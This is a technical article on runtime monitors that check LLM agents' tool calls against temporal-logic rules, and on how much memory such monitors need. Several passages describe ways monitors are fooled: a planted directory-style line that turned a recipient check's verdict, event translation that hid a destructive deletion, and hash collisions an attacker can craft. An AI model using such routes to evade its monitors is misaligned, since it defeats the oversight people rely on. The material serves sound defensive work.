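# How the memory of first-order temporal monitors grows over long agent sessions

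## Rules over tool calls and what a monitor must remember

Runtime verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematical logic to reason about programs. In runtime verification, a program called a monitor checks what a running system does against a precisely stated rule. It reads events one at a time and reports after each one whether the rule holds so far. One recent application is to AI agents built on language models. These agents act by calling tools, which are functions that read mail, write files or move money. At each step, the agent chooses which tool to call and with what arguments.

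Some rules concern a single call, such as a ban on transfers above a certain amount. Others link the arguments of calls at different times, such as a rule that the agent may mail only people whom an earlier lookup returned. Temporal logic adds operators such as "at some earlier time" to ordinary logic, so it can express the order of events. First-order temporal logic also has variables, which range over the arguments. To check a first-order rule, a monitor has to keep values from earlier events, and an agent that works for hours uses more and more files, recipients and accounts. How much the monitor must keep depends on the form of the rule, and for some rules there is no upper limit.

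### From tool calls to events

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's trace, the raw record of its work, as consisting of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results. Usually, a translation step turns each relevant entry into an event, a name with arguments such as open(report), before a monitor reads it. One recorded attack that Kekatos and colleagues replayed has four calls: a database search, a read, a request to confirm a deletion, and the deletion. Their translation dropped the first two and turned the others into an approval followed by a destructive action, so a rule against destructive actions without prior approval raised no alarm.

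Suppose a user wants an agent to correct a report and share a budget with a colleague, Ana. After translation, the session has twelve events.

| No. | Time | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | request(q1) | The user asks for a correction to the report |
| 2 | 09:01 | request(q2) | The user asks the agent to share the budget with Ana |
| 3 | 09:02 | listed(ana) | A contact lookup returns Ana's address |
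| 4 | 09:03 | open(report) | The agent opens the report |
| 5 | 09:04 | write(report) | The agent writes to it |
| 6 | 09:05 | open(budget) | The agent opens the budget |
| 7 | 09:06 | close(report) | The agent closes the report |
| 8 | 09:07 | write(report) | The agent writes to the report again |
| 9 | 09:10 | approve(budget, ana) | The agent asks for permission to share, and the user agrees |
| 10 | 09:11 | share(budget, ana) | The agent shares the budget |
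| 11 | 09:12 | send(eve) | The agent mails Eve, whose address stood in the text of the report |
| 12 | 09:13 | answer(q2) | The agent reports the second request as done |

A monitor can work offline, on a finished log, or online, as events arrive. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a program that does both. A monitor for agents can also judge a call before the agent carries it out. Agent-C, presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), appends the proposed call to the trace and checks whether the longer trace would still comply with the rules. If it would not, the model has to generate a different call.

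A monitor's verdict depends as much on how the session is translated into events as on the logic. For example, whether listed(eve) appears in the trace depends on what counts as the result of a lookup. Kekatos and colleagues took 203 runs that their recipient rule had flagged and planted one line, formatted like a directory entry, in the text the agent had read. The verdict flipped to "known contact" in 99% of the runs. When they accepted only results of lookups the agent itself had issued, the figure fell to zero.

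### Four rules

Four rules cover most of what makes monitoring easy or hard. In the formulas, ∀ means "for every", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

| Rule | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient rule | Mail goes only to recipients that an earlier lookup listed | ∀r (send(r) → P listed(r)) |
| File rule | The agent writes a file only while it is open | ∀f (write(f) → (¬close(f) S open(f))) |
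| Approval rule | A share needs approval of that file and that recipient within 24 hours | ∀f ∀r (share(f,r) → P[0,24h] approve(f,r)) |
| Order rule | The agent answers requests in the order in which they arrived | ∀x ∀y ((answer(y) ∧ P(request(y) ∧ ⊖P request(x))) → ⊖P answer(x)) |

P stands for "at some time up to now", S for "since", and ⊖ for "at the previous step". The file rule means that if the agent writes f, then it opened f at some point and has not closed it since. In the order rule, P(request(y) ∧ ⊖P request(x)) is true of pairs in which x arrived before y. If the agent now answers y, it must already have answered x.

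The recipient rule is nearly identical to one that Kekatos and colleagues ran on recorded agent traces. They also tested a 24-hour consent rule, which accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. They had to write the logs for that test themselves because none of the three attack benchmarks they examined records clock times. The file and order rules adapt examples from *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, the paper by Havelund, Peled and Ulus that introduced the monitor DejaVu. Their order rule describes a queue and has three companion conditions: each item enters at most once, leaves at most once, and leaves only after it has entered. Without the first condition, the same request could arrive twice. The formula would then apply with x and y both equal to that request, and the agent could not answer it without having answered it before.

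### What the operators mean

Number the events 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let an assignment give a value to each free variable, meaning each variable that no quantifier binds. One assignment for f is f = report. With φ and ψ standing for arbitrary formulas, the definitions of Havelund and colleagues come to the following:

- open(f) holds at event i if event i is open(v), where v is the value that the assignment gives to f.
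- φ S ψ holds at event i if ψ held at some event j ≤ i, and φ held at every event after j up to and including i.
- P φ is short for "true S φ": φ holds now or held at some earlier event.
- ⊖φ holds at event i if i > 1 and φ held at event i − 1.
- ∃x φ holds if at least one value of x makes φ true, and ∀x φ is short for ¬∃x ¬φ.

None of these clauses refers to an event later than i, so the verdict at event 8 is final when event 8 arrives. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) attaches a time interval to the operator and a clock time to each event. For the approval rule, P[0,24h] φ then holds if φ held at the current event or at an earlier one that is at most 24 hours old.

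In the session, ¬close(f) S open(f) holds for the report at events 4, 5 and 6 and stops holding at event 7, which closes the file. That is right for a rule about writing, but for a rule about closing, the monitor has to check whether the formula held at the previous event. Havelund and colleagues write this rule as ∀f (close(f) → ⊖(¬close(f) S open(f))). Without the ⊖, every ordinary close would violate the rule, because the closing event makes the "since" part false.

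Conventions also differ for the first event, which has no predecessor. In the definition above, ⊖φ is false there. In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), Havelund and Roşu instead treated the past before the first event as a repetition of that event, so that ⊖φ has the same value as φ there. They argued that a monitor may start at any moment, and that an unchanged past is the best guess. Under the order rule, request q1, the first event of the session, would then count as having arrived before itself, and the agent could never answer it without an alarm.

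### Sets of values and the step from one event to the next

A formula with a free variable is true for some values and false for others. A monitor can compute the whole set of values for which the formula holds now, instead of checking one value at a time. The notation ⟦φ⟧ᵢ means this set for the formula φ at event i. For example, ⟦open(f)⟧₄ is {report}. With two free variables, the set contains pairs. At event 2, request(y) holds for y = q2 and ⊖P request(x) holds for x = q1, so their conjunction holds only for the pair (x = q1, y = q2).

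Under this reading, "and" is set intersection, "or" is union, and "not" is complement. If two parts of a formula have different variables, the monitor extends each set with all possible values of the variables it lacks before combining them. The quantifier ∃x removes x from every combination. A formula without free variables denotes either the empty set, which means false, or the set containing only the empty assignment, which means true.

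Read literally, the definition of S refers to the whole history. A monitor that followed it word for word would have to store every event. A short argument shows that it need not. Suppose φ S ψ holds at event i, so that ψ held at some event j ≤ i. Either j = i, and then ψ holds now and there is no later event at which φ could fail. Or j < i, and then φ holds now, and ψ at j together with φ at every event from j + 1 to i − 1 is exactly the condition for φ S ψ at event i − 1. Both steps also work in reverse. Hence φ S ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ S ψ held one step ago. In terms of sets:

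⟦φ S ψ⟧ᵢ = ⟦ψ⟧ᵢ ∪ (⟦φ⟧ᵢ ∩ ⟦φ S ψ⟧ᵢ₋₁)

Every set is empty before the first event. For P, φ is always true, so the new set is just the old set plus whatever satisfies ψ now.

For the file rule, the equation takes the set of open files, removes the file that the current event closes, and adds the file that the event opens. The first three events open nothing, so the set is empty when event 4 arrives.

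| Event | ⟦¬close(f) S open(f)⟧ after the event | Does the file rule hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 4: open(report) | {report} | yes |
| 5: write(report) | {report} | yes, the report is in the set |
| 6: open(budget) | {report, budget} | yes |
| 7: close(report) | {budget} | yes |
| 8: write(report) | {budget} | no, the report is not in the set |
| 9 to 12 | {budget} | yes, there is no write |

The quantifier ∀f ranges over all possible file names, including those that have never appeared, but the monitor checks only one name at event 8 because the implication is true for every file the agent is not writing at that moment. MonPoly uses this by evaluating the negated rule. It computes the values of f that satisfy write(f) ∧ ¬(¬close(f) S open(f)), which at event 8 gives {report}, and outputs the file name with the alarm.

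Intermediate results can be infinite. At event 7, for example, ¬close(f) is true of every possible name except "report". This causes no problem in the file rule, because the equation intersects that infinite set with the finite set of files that were open before. Not every rule includes such an intersection, and one of the main differences between monitoring tools is how they handle negation. DejaVu can represent complements directly, while MonPoly restricts where negation may appear so that every intermediate result is finite.

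The other two violations in the session follow in the same way. P listed(r) denotes {ana} after event 3 and still does at event 11, so mailing Eve at event 11 is a violation. At event 12 the agent answers q2, although the stored pair shows that q1 arrived first and q1 has not yet been answered. The share at event 10 passes because the approval for exactly that file and recipient is one minute old.

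### The same rule without variables

Without its arguments, the file rule is write → (¬close S open). Rules like this, with no variables, are propositional, and monitoring them takes little memory. Havelund and Roşu translate such a rule into a small program with two arrays of bits, one for the current event and one for the previous event. Each array has one bit for every part of the formula, so a formula with parts numbered 0 to m needs 2(m + 1) bits. The file rule without arguments has six parts, counting the rule itself, and so needs twelve bits. Havelund and Roşu point out that only one bit per temporal operator has to survive to the next event. The only temporal operator here is S, so the monitor carries over a single bit, which records whether something is open. It turns the bit on at an "open", turns it off at a "close", and otherwise leaves it alone. The memory required does not grow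 with the number of events.

In the example session, this one-bit monitor gives the right verdict, but only by luck. The bit turns off at event 7, so the write at event 8 raises an alarm. A legitimate write to the budget at event 8 would also have raised an alarm. If the agent had closed the report before opening the budget, the bit would have been on at event 8 and the monitor would have missed the violation.

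*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for an agent that books travel and must check a route's distance before booking. A check of Toronto–Chicago must not count as a check of Toronto–Montreal, and a short distance on one route must not rule out flights on all the others. The paper's system therefore tracks each pair of cities separately. Propositional rules are still useful for some agents. For example, TemporalGuard, described in the survey *SoK* (2026), checks past-time rules without variables over conversations with a language model.

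Kekatos and colleagues measured how much the arguments contribute in practice on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of agents under attack. In its banking tasks, a rule that checked only the type of action fired on 44% of harmless runs and 79.2% of successful attacks. A rule that compared the payee with payees in earlier account data fired on 24% of harmless runs and 70% of successful attacks. There were only 25 harmless runs, so the 44% and 24% figures are imprecise. Across all the models in the benchmark, however, comparing payees removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs and added none, so the gain in precision is real, although the rule detected somewhat fewer attacks.

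Variables add little when the file names are known in advance. A rule over ten known files is ten copies of the one-bit rule and needs ten bits, and the set of open files is a list of the copies whose bit is on. But an agent can introduce new file names at any event, so the number of copies has no fixed limit. *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* (2018) draws the same contrast between the fixed memory of propositional monitoring and a number of data values that may grow with the length of the trace.

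### Events, distinct values and stored combinations

Three quantities can grow during a session, and the phrase "the length of the session" does not distinguish them. The number of events is the length of the trace after translation. It can differ greatly from the number of tool calls. Kekatos and colleagues, for example, obtained only 357 events that mattered to their rules from the 483 attack chains of the STAC benchmark. The number of distinct values is the number of different files, recipients, requests and so on that have appeared. The example session has six (q1, q2, ana, report, budget and eve). The number of stored combinations is the total size of the sets that the monitor carries from one event to the next.

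The three can move almost independently. Each of the following sessions has 10,000 events.

| Session and rule | Distinct values | Most combinations stored at once |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens one file and writes to it 9,999 times; file rule | 1 | 1 |
| The agent opens and closes 5,000 files, one after another; file rule | 5,000 | 1 |
| The agent opens 10,000 files and closes none; file rule | 10,000 | 10,000 |
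| 10,000 requests arrive and the agent answers none; order rule | 10,000 | 49,995,000 pairs, besides the requests themselves |

The figure for the order rule comes from its two variables. Each new request forms a pair with every earlier one, so n requests give n(n − 1)/2 pairs, far more than there are events. A general-purpose monitor works from the formula, which denotes these pairs, so it stores them even though a plain list of the requests in order of arrival would hold the same information in 10,000 entries.

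Basin and colleagues prove that, under certain restrictions, their table-based monitor needs space at most polynomial in the number of distinct values that have appeared so far. This limit is reassuring for the first session in the table, where a single value accounts for 10,000 events, but much less so for the last session, where the polynomial is already quadratic.

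## Which rules need memory that grows with the session

An upper limit on one monitor's memory does not show whether a better design could use less. Some rules, however, force every correct monitor to store more and more values as the session grows. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, call a monitor trace-length independent if its efficiency does not decline as it observes more events. For this condition, *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) requires that neither the monitor's time nor its space depend on the length of the trace. Every rule of propositional temporal logic has such a monitor, so a propositional monitor that slows down over a long session does so because of its design. Bauer and colleagues point out that when rules contain variables, trace-length dependence can be a property of the rule as well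 as of the monitor.

*Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013), which presents a monitor for Android phones, uses a slightly different criterion, under which the monitor may keep only a fixed number of states of the history. The two criteria agree for rules without variables, because each state then has a fixed size. But when a rule has variables, a single state can contain a table of ten thousand recipients, so a memory bound has to count the bits in the evaluation state.

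### Variables that link events

Compare two rules about mail:

- Folder rule: once the agent has read any file outside the project folder, it mails only company addresses. ∀r (send(r) → (internal(r) ∨ ¬P ∃f (read(f) ∧ outside(f))))
- Blocking rule: the agent never mails an address that the user has blocked. ∀r (send(r) → ¬P blocked(r))

The folder rule needs only one bit, even though it has more variables. The formula after P has no free variable, so the monitor only has to record whether such a read has ever happened, not the file's name. In the blocking rule, the variable r connects the current event to an earlier one, so the monitor has to store the addresses the user blocked. In general, if no temporal operator in a rule applies to a formula with free variables, the monitor needs one bit per temporal operator, however many values appear. Some rules that do apply a temporal operator to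 a formula with free variables also need only bounded memory. For example, the rule ∀f (write(f) → ⊖open(f)) has a free variable after ⊖, but the monitor only has to store the file name from the previous event.

Some tests on values need no memory in the monitor because another program performs them. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a phone app that may send text messages only to numbers in the user's contacts. In their logic, "contact" never appears in the trace but stands for a program that queries the contact database each time the app sends a message. A monitor for an agent could check recipients against a company directory in the same way and store nothing. That rule would require the address to be in the directory at the time of the check, whereas the recipient rule requires an earlier lookup to have returned it.

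### What an algorithm can decide in advance

Bauer and colleagues compare propositional linear temporal logic (LTL) with their first-order version, LTL^FO, on four problems. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any trace satisfies a rule. The word problem is to decide whether the rule holds on a given finite trace. The model checking problem is to decide whether every trace of a given finite-state system satisfies the rule. The prefix problem is to decide whether the events so far guarantee that every possible continuation satisfies the rule, or that every one violates it.

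| | Satisfiability | Word problem | Model checking | Prefix problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSpace-complete | At most bilinear time | PSpace-complete | PSpace-complete |
| LTL^FO | Undecidable | PSpace-complete | In ExpSpace, PSpace-hard | Undecidable |

Bilinear time is proportional to the length of the rule times the length of the trace. PSpace-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and ExpSpace is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

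The first-order word problem is easier for a monitor than its entry suggests. The hardness proof uses a trace with one event and only two data values, so all the difficulty comes from a long chain of quantifiers in the rule. For a rule with two variables, a monitor only has to try pairs of values. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) proves the same result for a logic whose variables take their values from the current event, and notes that the problem takes polynomial time without data.

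Because the prefix problem is undecidable, no monitor can give the earliest possible verdict for every rule. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which is also undecidable. An instance is a list of pairs of bit strings, and a solution is a sequence of these pairs, with repetitions allowed, whose left strings join to form the same string as their right strings. A program can check in finite time whether a given string comes from a solution, so a rule may use this check as a test on values. One such rule is "the next event contains a string that solves this instance". If the instance has no solution, every continuation violates the rule, and a monitor with the earliest possible verdict would have to report this immediately. The monitor would therefore decide whether each instance has a solution.

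In *Monitoring of data-centric business rules and processes*, Vegliach (2013) traces the difficulty to the demand for the earliest possible verdict. A monitor that may answer "unknown" for longer can still be correct whenever it gives a definite verdict. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu accept the same compromise. Given the contradictory rule that p always holds and also fails at some later point, their monitor reports the violation only when it reaches an event at which p is false. The recipient, file, approval and order rules look only at the past, so a monitor can solve the word problem after every event, checking whether the events so far satisfy the rule.

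No algorithm can determine, for every rule in Bauer and colleagues' logic, whether monitoring it needs growing memory. They had not investigated this question, but a small change to their construction proves the result. The change combines the blocking rule with a requirement that the session's first event contain a solution to a given instance of the Post correspondence problem. If the instance has no solution, every trace violates the combined rule and a monitor needs no memory. If it has one, a session can begin with that solution, and the monitor must then remember every blocked address. An algorithm that could tell which rules need growing memory would therefore decide the Post correspondence problem, which is undecidable.

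This rules out a general test, but restricted languages can still have one. Cerna, Schreiner and Kutsia studied the core of LogicGuard, a language for monitoring network traffic. They first proved the soundness of an analysis that determines, from the specification alone, whether the monitor can work with a finite set of past messages. Their 2016 paper, *Space Analysis of a Predicate Logic Fragment*, adds bounds on how many unfinished checks the monitor holds while it waits for later messages. For "this message and the next two are true", at most two unfinished checks remain after any message. The calculated bounds can be too high. Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, find a related limit for rules about numbers. Monitoring that considers all possible continuations is decidable if the rule never compares variables at different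 points in time, and undecidable in general if it does.

### Rewriting the formula, or running automata

Growth can also come from a wasteful monitor. A common method is formula rewriting, also called progression, which replaces the rule after each event by what remains to be satisfied. In LTL^FO, the blocking rule reads G ∀x:blocked. G ∀y:send. x ≠ y. Here G means "from now on", and ∀x:blocked ranges over the values that appear with "blocked" in the current event. To process an event under Gφ, the monitor rewrites φ for that event and adds Gφ again for the rest of the trace. After blocked(eve), it therefore holds two conditions:

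(G ∀y:send. eve ≠ y) ∧ (G ∀x:blocked. G ∀y:send. x ≠ y)

If the user blocks Eve again, plain rewriting adds a second copy of the condition about Eve. The formula grows even though the repeated block gives the monitor no new information. Identical copies are easy to remove, but it is harder to detect different formulas that have the same meaning.

Bauer and colleagues propose spawning automata instead. They translate the outermost level of the rule into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences, and treat each quantified part as a proposition without variables. When an event arrives, the automaton starts a smaller automaton for each value in that event to which a quantifier applies. For "every", all of these must accept the rest of the trace, and for "some", at least one must. The monitor runs one such automaton for the rule and another for its negation. It drops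 a run once one of the run's obligations fails, and deletes obligations that later events have met. The monitor reports a violation if no run for the rule survives, and reports that the rule holds permanently if no run for the negation survives. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown". Bauer and colleagues prove that every definite verdict is correct, but the monitor may not reach one at the earliest possible moment. Most of the construction happens before the session starts, because the automata for each level depend only on the rule and later just receive new values.

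The experiment used five random traces of 100 events for each of four formulas, and measured the length of the rewritten formula and the number of automaton states. For one formula, once a certain test had succeeded, rewriting added another copy of the same condition at every event, while the automata stayed roughly the same size. For two others, the automata were smaller, but the gap did not widen much over time. For the fourth, both monitors tended to grow. That formula requires every value that occurs with p to occur later with s. If one event contains p(1) and p(2) and the next contains p(3), p(4) and p(5), the monitor has to store each of the five values until it occurs with s. Because the traces were short and formula symbols and automaton states are different units, the experiment compares how the two methods grow but gives little information about memory use in bytes.

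For rules that need only bounded memory, Bauer and colleagues give a size limit of O(|σ|^d · 2^c), where |σ| is the size of the current event, d is the nesting depth of quantifiers, and c is the number of relevant subformulas and their negations. This limit does not depend on the length of the trace. Their claim that the monitor is trace-length independent for every rule that permits it is too strong if taken literally. For example, if the blocking rule also required the agent to mail, at some point, an address that differs from itself, no trace could satisfy it. An ideal monitor would report a violation immediately and store nothing. The spawning automaton instead treats the impossible requirement as a proposition that may still come true, and keeps a smaller automaton for every blocked address while it waits.

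### A lower bound for the recipient rule

Showing that no monitor can avoid growth requires an argument that does not depend on how the monitor works. Suppose there are N possible recipients, and consider histories in which lookups have listed exactly n of them and nothing else has happened. If two such histories list different sets of recipients, some recipient r is in the first set but not the second, because both sets have n members. If the agent now sends mail to r, the rule holds after one history and fails after the other.

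A monitor's later verdicts depend only on its evaluation state and the later events. If the state were the same after both histories, the verdict on send(r) would also be the same, so it would be wrong for one of them. Different sets therefore require different states. There are C(N,n) = N!/(n!(N − n)!) sets of n recipients, and b bits can distinguish at most 2^b states. An exact monitor therefore needs at least log₂ C(N,n) bits, whether it uses tables, automata, decision diagrams or any other representation.

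Let n = 10,000 and let each recipient have a 64-bit identifier, so N = 2⁶⁴. Then log₂ C(N,n) is about 521,500 bits, which is 65 kB, or 52 bits per recipient. A plain list of the identifiers takes 80 kB. The extra 15 kB encodes their order, which the recipient rule never uses.

So the growth is unavoidable but very small. For a million recipients, the bound is 5.7 MB, which fits easily in an ordinary computer's memory. If a monitor needs gigabytes for this rule and ten thousand recipients, the cause is its representation or its bookkeeping.

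If an agent can mail only the 1,000 people in a fixed directory, the monitor needs at most one bit per person, so its state never exceeds 125 bytes. Likewise, a rule over ten known files needs only ten bits.

### The order of waiting requests

For the order rule, suppose two histories contain the same n requests in different orders, and the agent has answered none of them. At the earliest position where the orders differ, the first history has request a and the second has request b. If the agent answers the requests before that position, which are the same in both histories, and then answers a, it follows the rule in the first history but violates it in the second, where b arrived before a and is still waiting.

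The monitor must therefore be in a different state for each of the n! possible orders, which takes at least log₂(n!) bits. For 10,000 waiting requests, that is about 118,500 bits, or 15 kB, in addition to the memory needed to record which requests are waiting. If the agent may answer only requests that have arrived, as one of the rule's companion conditions requires, the same argument shows that the monitor also needs different states for lists with different members. With 64-bit identifiers, the total comes to 80 kB, the size of a plain list in order of arrival.

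No exact monitor can use noticeably less memory than that list. A general-purpose monitor instead stores 49,995,000 pairs, which would take about 800 MB at two identifiers per pair, ten thousand times as much as the list.

### Four rules sorted by what drives their state

The same reasoning applies to the file and approval rules. A later write can distinguish two histories with different open files, and a later share can distinguish two with different valid approvals. A share can also distinguish two histories with the same approvals given at different times, if one approval has expired and the other hasn't. The monitor must therefore keep the time of the latest approval for each pair. With a clock that counts seconds, 24 hours contain 86,400 possible times, which adds about 16 bits per pair.

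| Rule | What the monitor must keep | When the state stays bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient rule | Every recipient listed so far | Lookups eventually return no new recipients |
| File rule | The files open at the moment | The number of files open at once has a limit |
| Approval rule | The pairs approved in the last 24 hours, with times | The number of pairs approved within 24 hours has a limit |
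| Order rule | The waiting requests, in order of arrival | The number of requests waiting at once has a limit |

Under a strict reading, all four rules are trace-length dependent, since the state for each can grow without limit in some session. Ordinary sessions are more likely to cause this growth for some rules than for others. If an agent closes its files and answers its requests, two of the four states stay small throughout the session. Good conduct does not limit the state for the recipient rule. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues designed their table-based monitor to discard whatever no current or future evaluation needs, but it has to keep listed recipients because they can matter at any later event.

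The approval rule has a further difficulty because it stores pairs of files and recipients. Fifty files and twenty recipients are only 70 distinct values, but they form 1,000 pairs, and the user may have approved any subset of them. Even without storing times, an exact monitor may need 1,000 bits to record which pairs were approved.

### Cases that change the sorting

If a trace has no close events, the file rule needs memory that grows with the session, as the recipient rule does. ¬close(f) is then always true, so ¬close(f) S open(f) means the same as P open(f), and the monitor has to remember every file the agent has ever opened. Close events can be missing because the agent leaves files open, because its file tool has no call for closing them, or because the translation into events drops that call. The monitor cannot distinguish these cases. Whoever writes the translation has to make sure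 that close events reach the monitor.

Conversely, a recipient rule can take the same form as the file rule. If a user can remove people from the list of permitted recipients, the condition becomes ¬removed(r) S listed(r), and each removal shrinks the state. The change saves no memory if nobody is ever removed.

Some rules require the monitor to remember that a value is no longer in use. Suppose an agent must never write to a file it has deleted, and it creates and deletes 5,000 temporary files one after another. At most one of these files exists at a time, but the monitor has to remember all 5,000 deletions because the agent could try to write to any of those names again. Similarly, the order rule comes with the condition that each request arrives at most once. To enforce that condition exactly, a monitor must keep the identifiers of all requests, including those the agent answered long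 ago.

If requests are numbered consecutively and always arrive in order, the monitor can replace the whole list with two counters, one holding the number of the last request to arrive and the other the number of the next one to answer. A repeated request is easy to recognize because its number is not the next in sequence. The lower bound does not apply here because it assumes that requests can arrive in any order.

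### Savings from hashes and tolerated errors

The bounds above hold for monitors that never err. A monitor can save memory by storing a hash of each value, a short bit string computed from it, instead of the value itself, but it can then err because two values can have the same hash. Under the recipient rule, it misses a violation when an unlisted recipient has the same hash as a listed one. It never raises a false alarm, because a listed recipient always matches its own hash. Under the blocking rule, it raises a false alarm when an unblocked address has the same hash as a blocked one, but it never misses a violation.

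A Bloom filter uses even less space. It is an array of bits. Storing a value turns on several bits chosen by hash functions, and the filter accepts a value if all of its bits are on. The following figures are for the recipient rule with 10,000 listed recipients.

| What the monitor stores | Memory | Chance of accepting a given unlisted recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit identifiers | 80 kB | 0 |
| 32-bit hashes | 40 kB | 1 in 430,000 |
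| 16-bit hashes | 20 kB | 1 in 7 |
| Bloom filter | 12 kB | 1 in 100 |

A counting argument limits how much memory such methods can save. Suppose each evaluation state must accept every listed identifier and accepts at most a fraction ε of all identifiers. A single state can serve at most C(εN,n) of the C(N,n) possible sets. The monitor therefore needs at least (1/ε)^n states, which require at least n · log₂(1/ε) bits. For an error rate of 1 in 100, this is 6.6 bits per recipient instead of 52, or about 8 kB for 10,000 recipients. The bound is still proportional to n. If the monitor may use only 12 kB and the list grows to 100,000 recipients, even the best method accepts about half of all unlisted recipients.

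These chances also assume that nobody chooses an address to deceive the monitor. An attacker who knows the 32-bit hash function and the list can expect to find a matching address after about 430,000 attempts, which takes a computer well under a second. Mixing a secret key into the hash or using a 128-bit cryptographic hash prevents this search. For 10,000 recipients, the 128-bit hashes take 160 kB, which is more than the 64-bit identifiers take but can be less than the full text of long addresses or file paths.

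Discarding entries has the opposite effect from hashing them. A monitor that keeps only the 1,000 most recently listed recipients raises false alarms about older ones but misses no violations. If it discards blocked addresses, it lets forbidden mail through. For the approval rule, rounding times to the hour reduces the storage per time from 16 bits to about 5. Rounding up lets some expired approvals pass, and rounding down rejects some that are still valid.

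Under the file rule, hashing can cause both missed violations and false alarms. If an unopened file has the same hash as an open one, the monitor accepts a forbidden write. If two open files share a hash and the agent closes one, a simple set of hashes loses the entry for both, and the next legitimate write to the other raises a false alarm. Keeping a count with each hash prevents that false alarm but not the missed violation. Under the order rule, the monitor compares each answer only with the request at the head of the list, so with a 16-bit hash, a given wrong answer has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching. If it does match, the monitor misses the violation and removes the wrong request from its list, so the correct answer to that request later looks like an error.

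## Storing histories as tables: space and time per event

General-purpose monitors for first-order rules usually store the past as tables, a method that comes from database research. A database may have to enforce a rule about how its contents change, for example that an employee's salary never falls, and checking this directly would require every earlier state of the database. Chomicki (1995), in *Efficient Checking of Temporal Integrity Constraints Using Bounded History Encoding*, showed how to avoid this for rules about the past. The database keeps only its current state and a table, called an auxiliary relation, for each temporal part of the rule. The table for a temporal part φ has one column per free variable and one row for each combination of values for which φ currently holds, so it is the set ⟦φ⟧ᵢ in the notation used above.

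In *Logical Data Expiration*, Toman describes all methods of this kind by three components: an initial state, a function that computes the next state from the old state and the new data, and a query that reads the answer from the state. This answer must always equal the original rule's answer on the full history. An encoding is bounded if the size of the state does not depend on the length of the history, though it may still depend on the number of distinct values.

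A bounded encoding has to discard redundant data as well as data that no later check can reach. If an agent looks up Ana 500 times, each lookup would justify a later mail to her, so a method that removes only unreachable data, as a garbage collector does, would keep all 500. The table for P listed(r) has only one row for Ana. Toman calls removing redundant data the crucial step towards a bounded encoding.

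However, the monitor can use the tables to check only the rules they were built for. If a user adds the recipient rule at event 5,000, its table starts out empty, and the monitor raises a false alarm whenever the agent mails someone it looked up before then and has not looked up since. To prevent this, the monitor would have to replay a saved log.

### One event, step by step

In 2008, Basin and colleagues extended Chomicki's method to rules that combine past operators with future operators of limited reach, and MonPoly implements their algorithm. Before the session starts, the algorithm replaces each temporal part of the negated rule with the name of a table. What remains is an ordinary database query, and its result after each event is the set of violations. The monitor evaluates the query from the inside out, with one table operation for each logical connective. Basin, Krstić and colleagues,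 in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, list the operations and the conditions under which they produce finite tables. The main ones are:

| Formula | Operation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| φ ∧ ψ | Join: combine the rows that agree on all shared variables | None |
| φ ∧ ¬ψ | Anti-join: keep the rows of φ that match no row of ψ | Every variable of ψ occurs in φ |
| φ ∨ ψ | Union: take the rows of both tables | φ and ψ have the same variables |
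| ∃x φ | Projection: delete column x, then any repeated rows | None |
| φ S ψ or ¬φ S ψ | Update of a stored table | Every variable of φ occurs in ψ |

The order rule uses most of these operations. Its negation is

answer(y) ∧ P(request(y) ∧ ⊖P request(x)) ∧ ¬⊖P answer(x)

The monitor needs a table of the requests that have arrived, for P request(x), a table of the requests that the agent has answered, for P answer(x), and a table of pairs in which x arrived before y. For ⊖, it reads the version of a table from the previous event. At event 2 of the example session, request(q2), the update goes as follows:

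1. The monitor reads the event. The table for "request" now has the single row q2, and the table for "answer" is empty.
2. It updates the innermost temporal part. The table of arrived requests was {q1} after event 1 and becomes {q1, q2}. The monitor keeps the old version for the moment because ⊖P request(x) refers to it.
3. It joins request(y) with that old version. The two tables share no variable, so the join combines every row of one with every row of the other. The result is the pair (x = q1, y = q2).
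4. It adds this pair to the table of pairs. Since the operator is P, all earlier rows stay. For a general φ S ψ, the monitor would keep only the earlier rows that satisfy φ now. This is how a closed file leaves the table for the file rule.
5. It evaluates the whole query. Because the table for "answer" is empty, the join with it is empty too, and there is no violation.
6. It discards the event and the old versions of the tables.

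At event 12, answer(q2), joining answer(y) with the table of pairs gives (q1, q2). The previous version of the table of answered requests is empty, so the anti-join removes nothing, and the monitor reports that the agent answered q2 while q1 was still waiting. To see only which request the agent answered too early, a user can put ∃x in front of the query. A projection then removes the first column and leaves q2.

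### Keeping every table finite

The conditions in the table of operations exclude some rules that people are likely to write. Suppose sharing a file requires a manager's approval, and someone writes this as ∀f ∀m (share(f) → P approve(m,f)). The negated rule, share(f) ∧ ¬P approve(m,f), is true for every m who has not approved the file, including infinitely many names that never appear in the session. MonPoly rejects it. Basin and colleagues discuss the same problem in their paper on the tool, using a rule about published reports, and note that no particular manager is responsible for a missing approval. The rejection is useful here because the formula requires approval from every possible manager. The intended rule is ∀f (share(f) → ∃m P approve(m,f)), and its negation meets the conditions.

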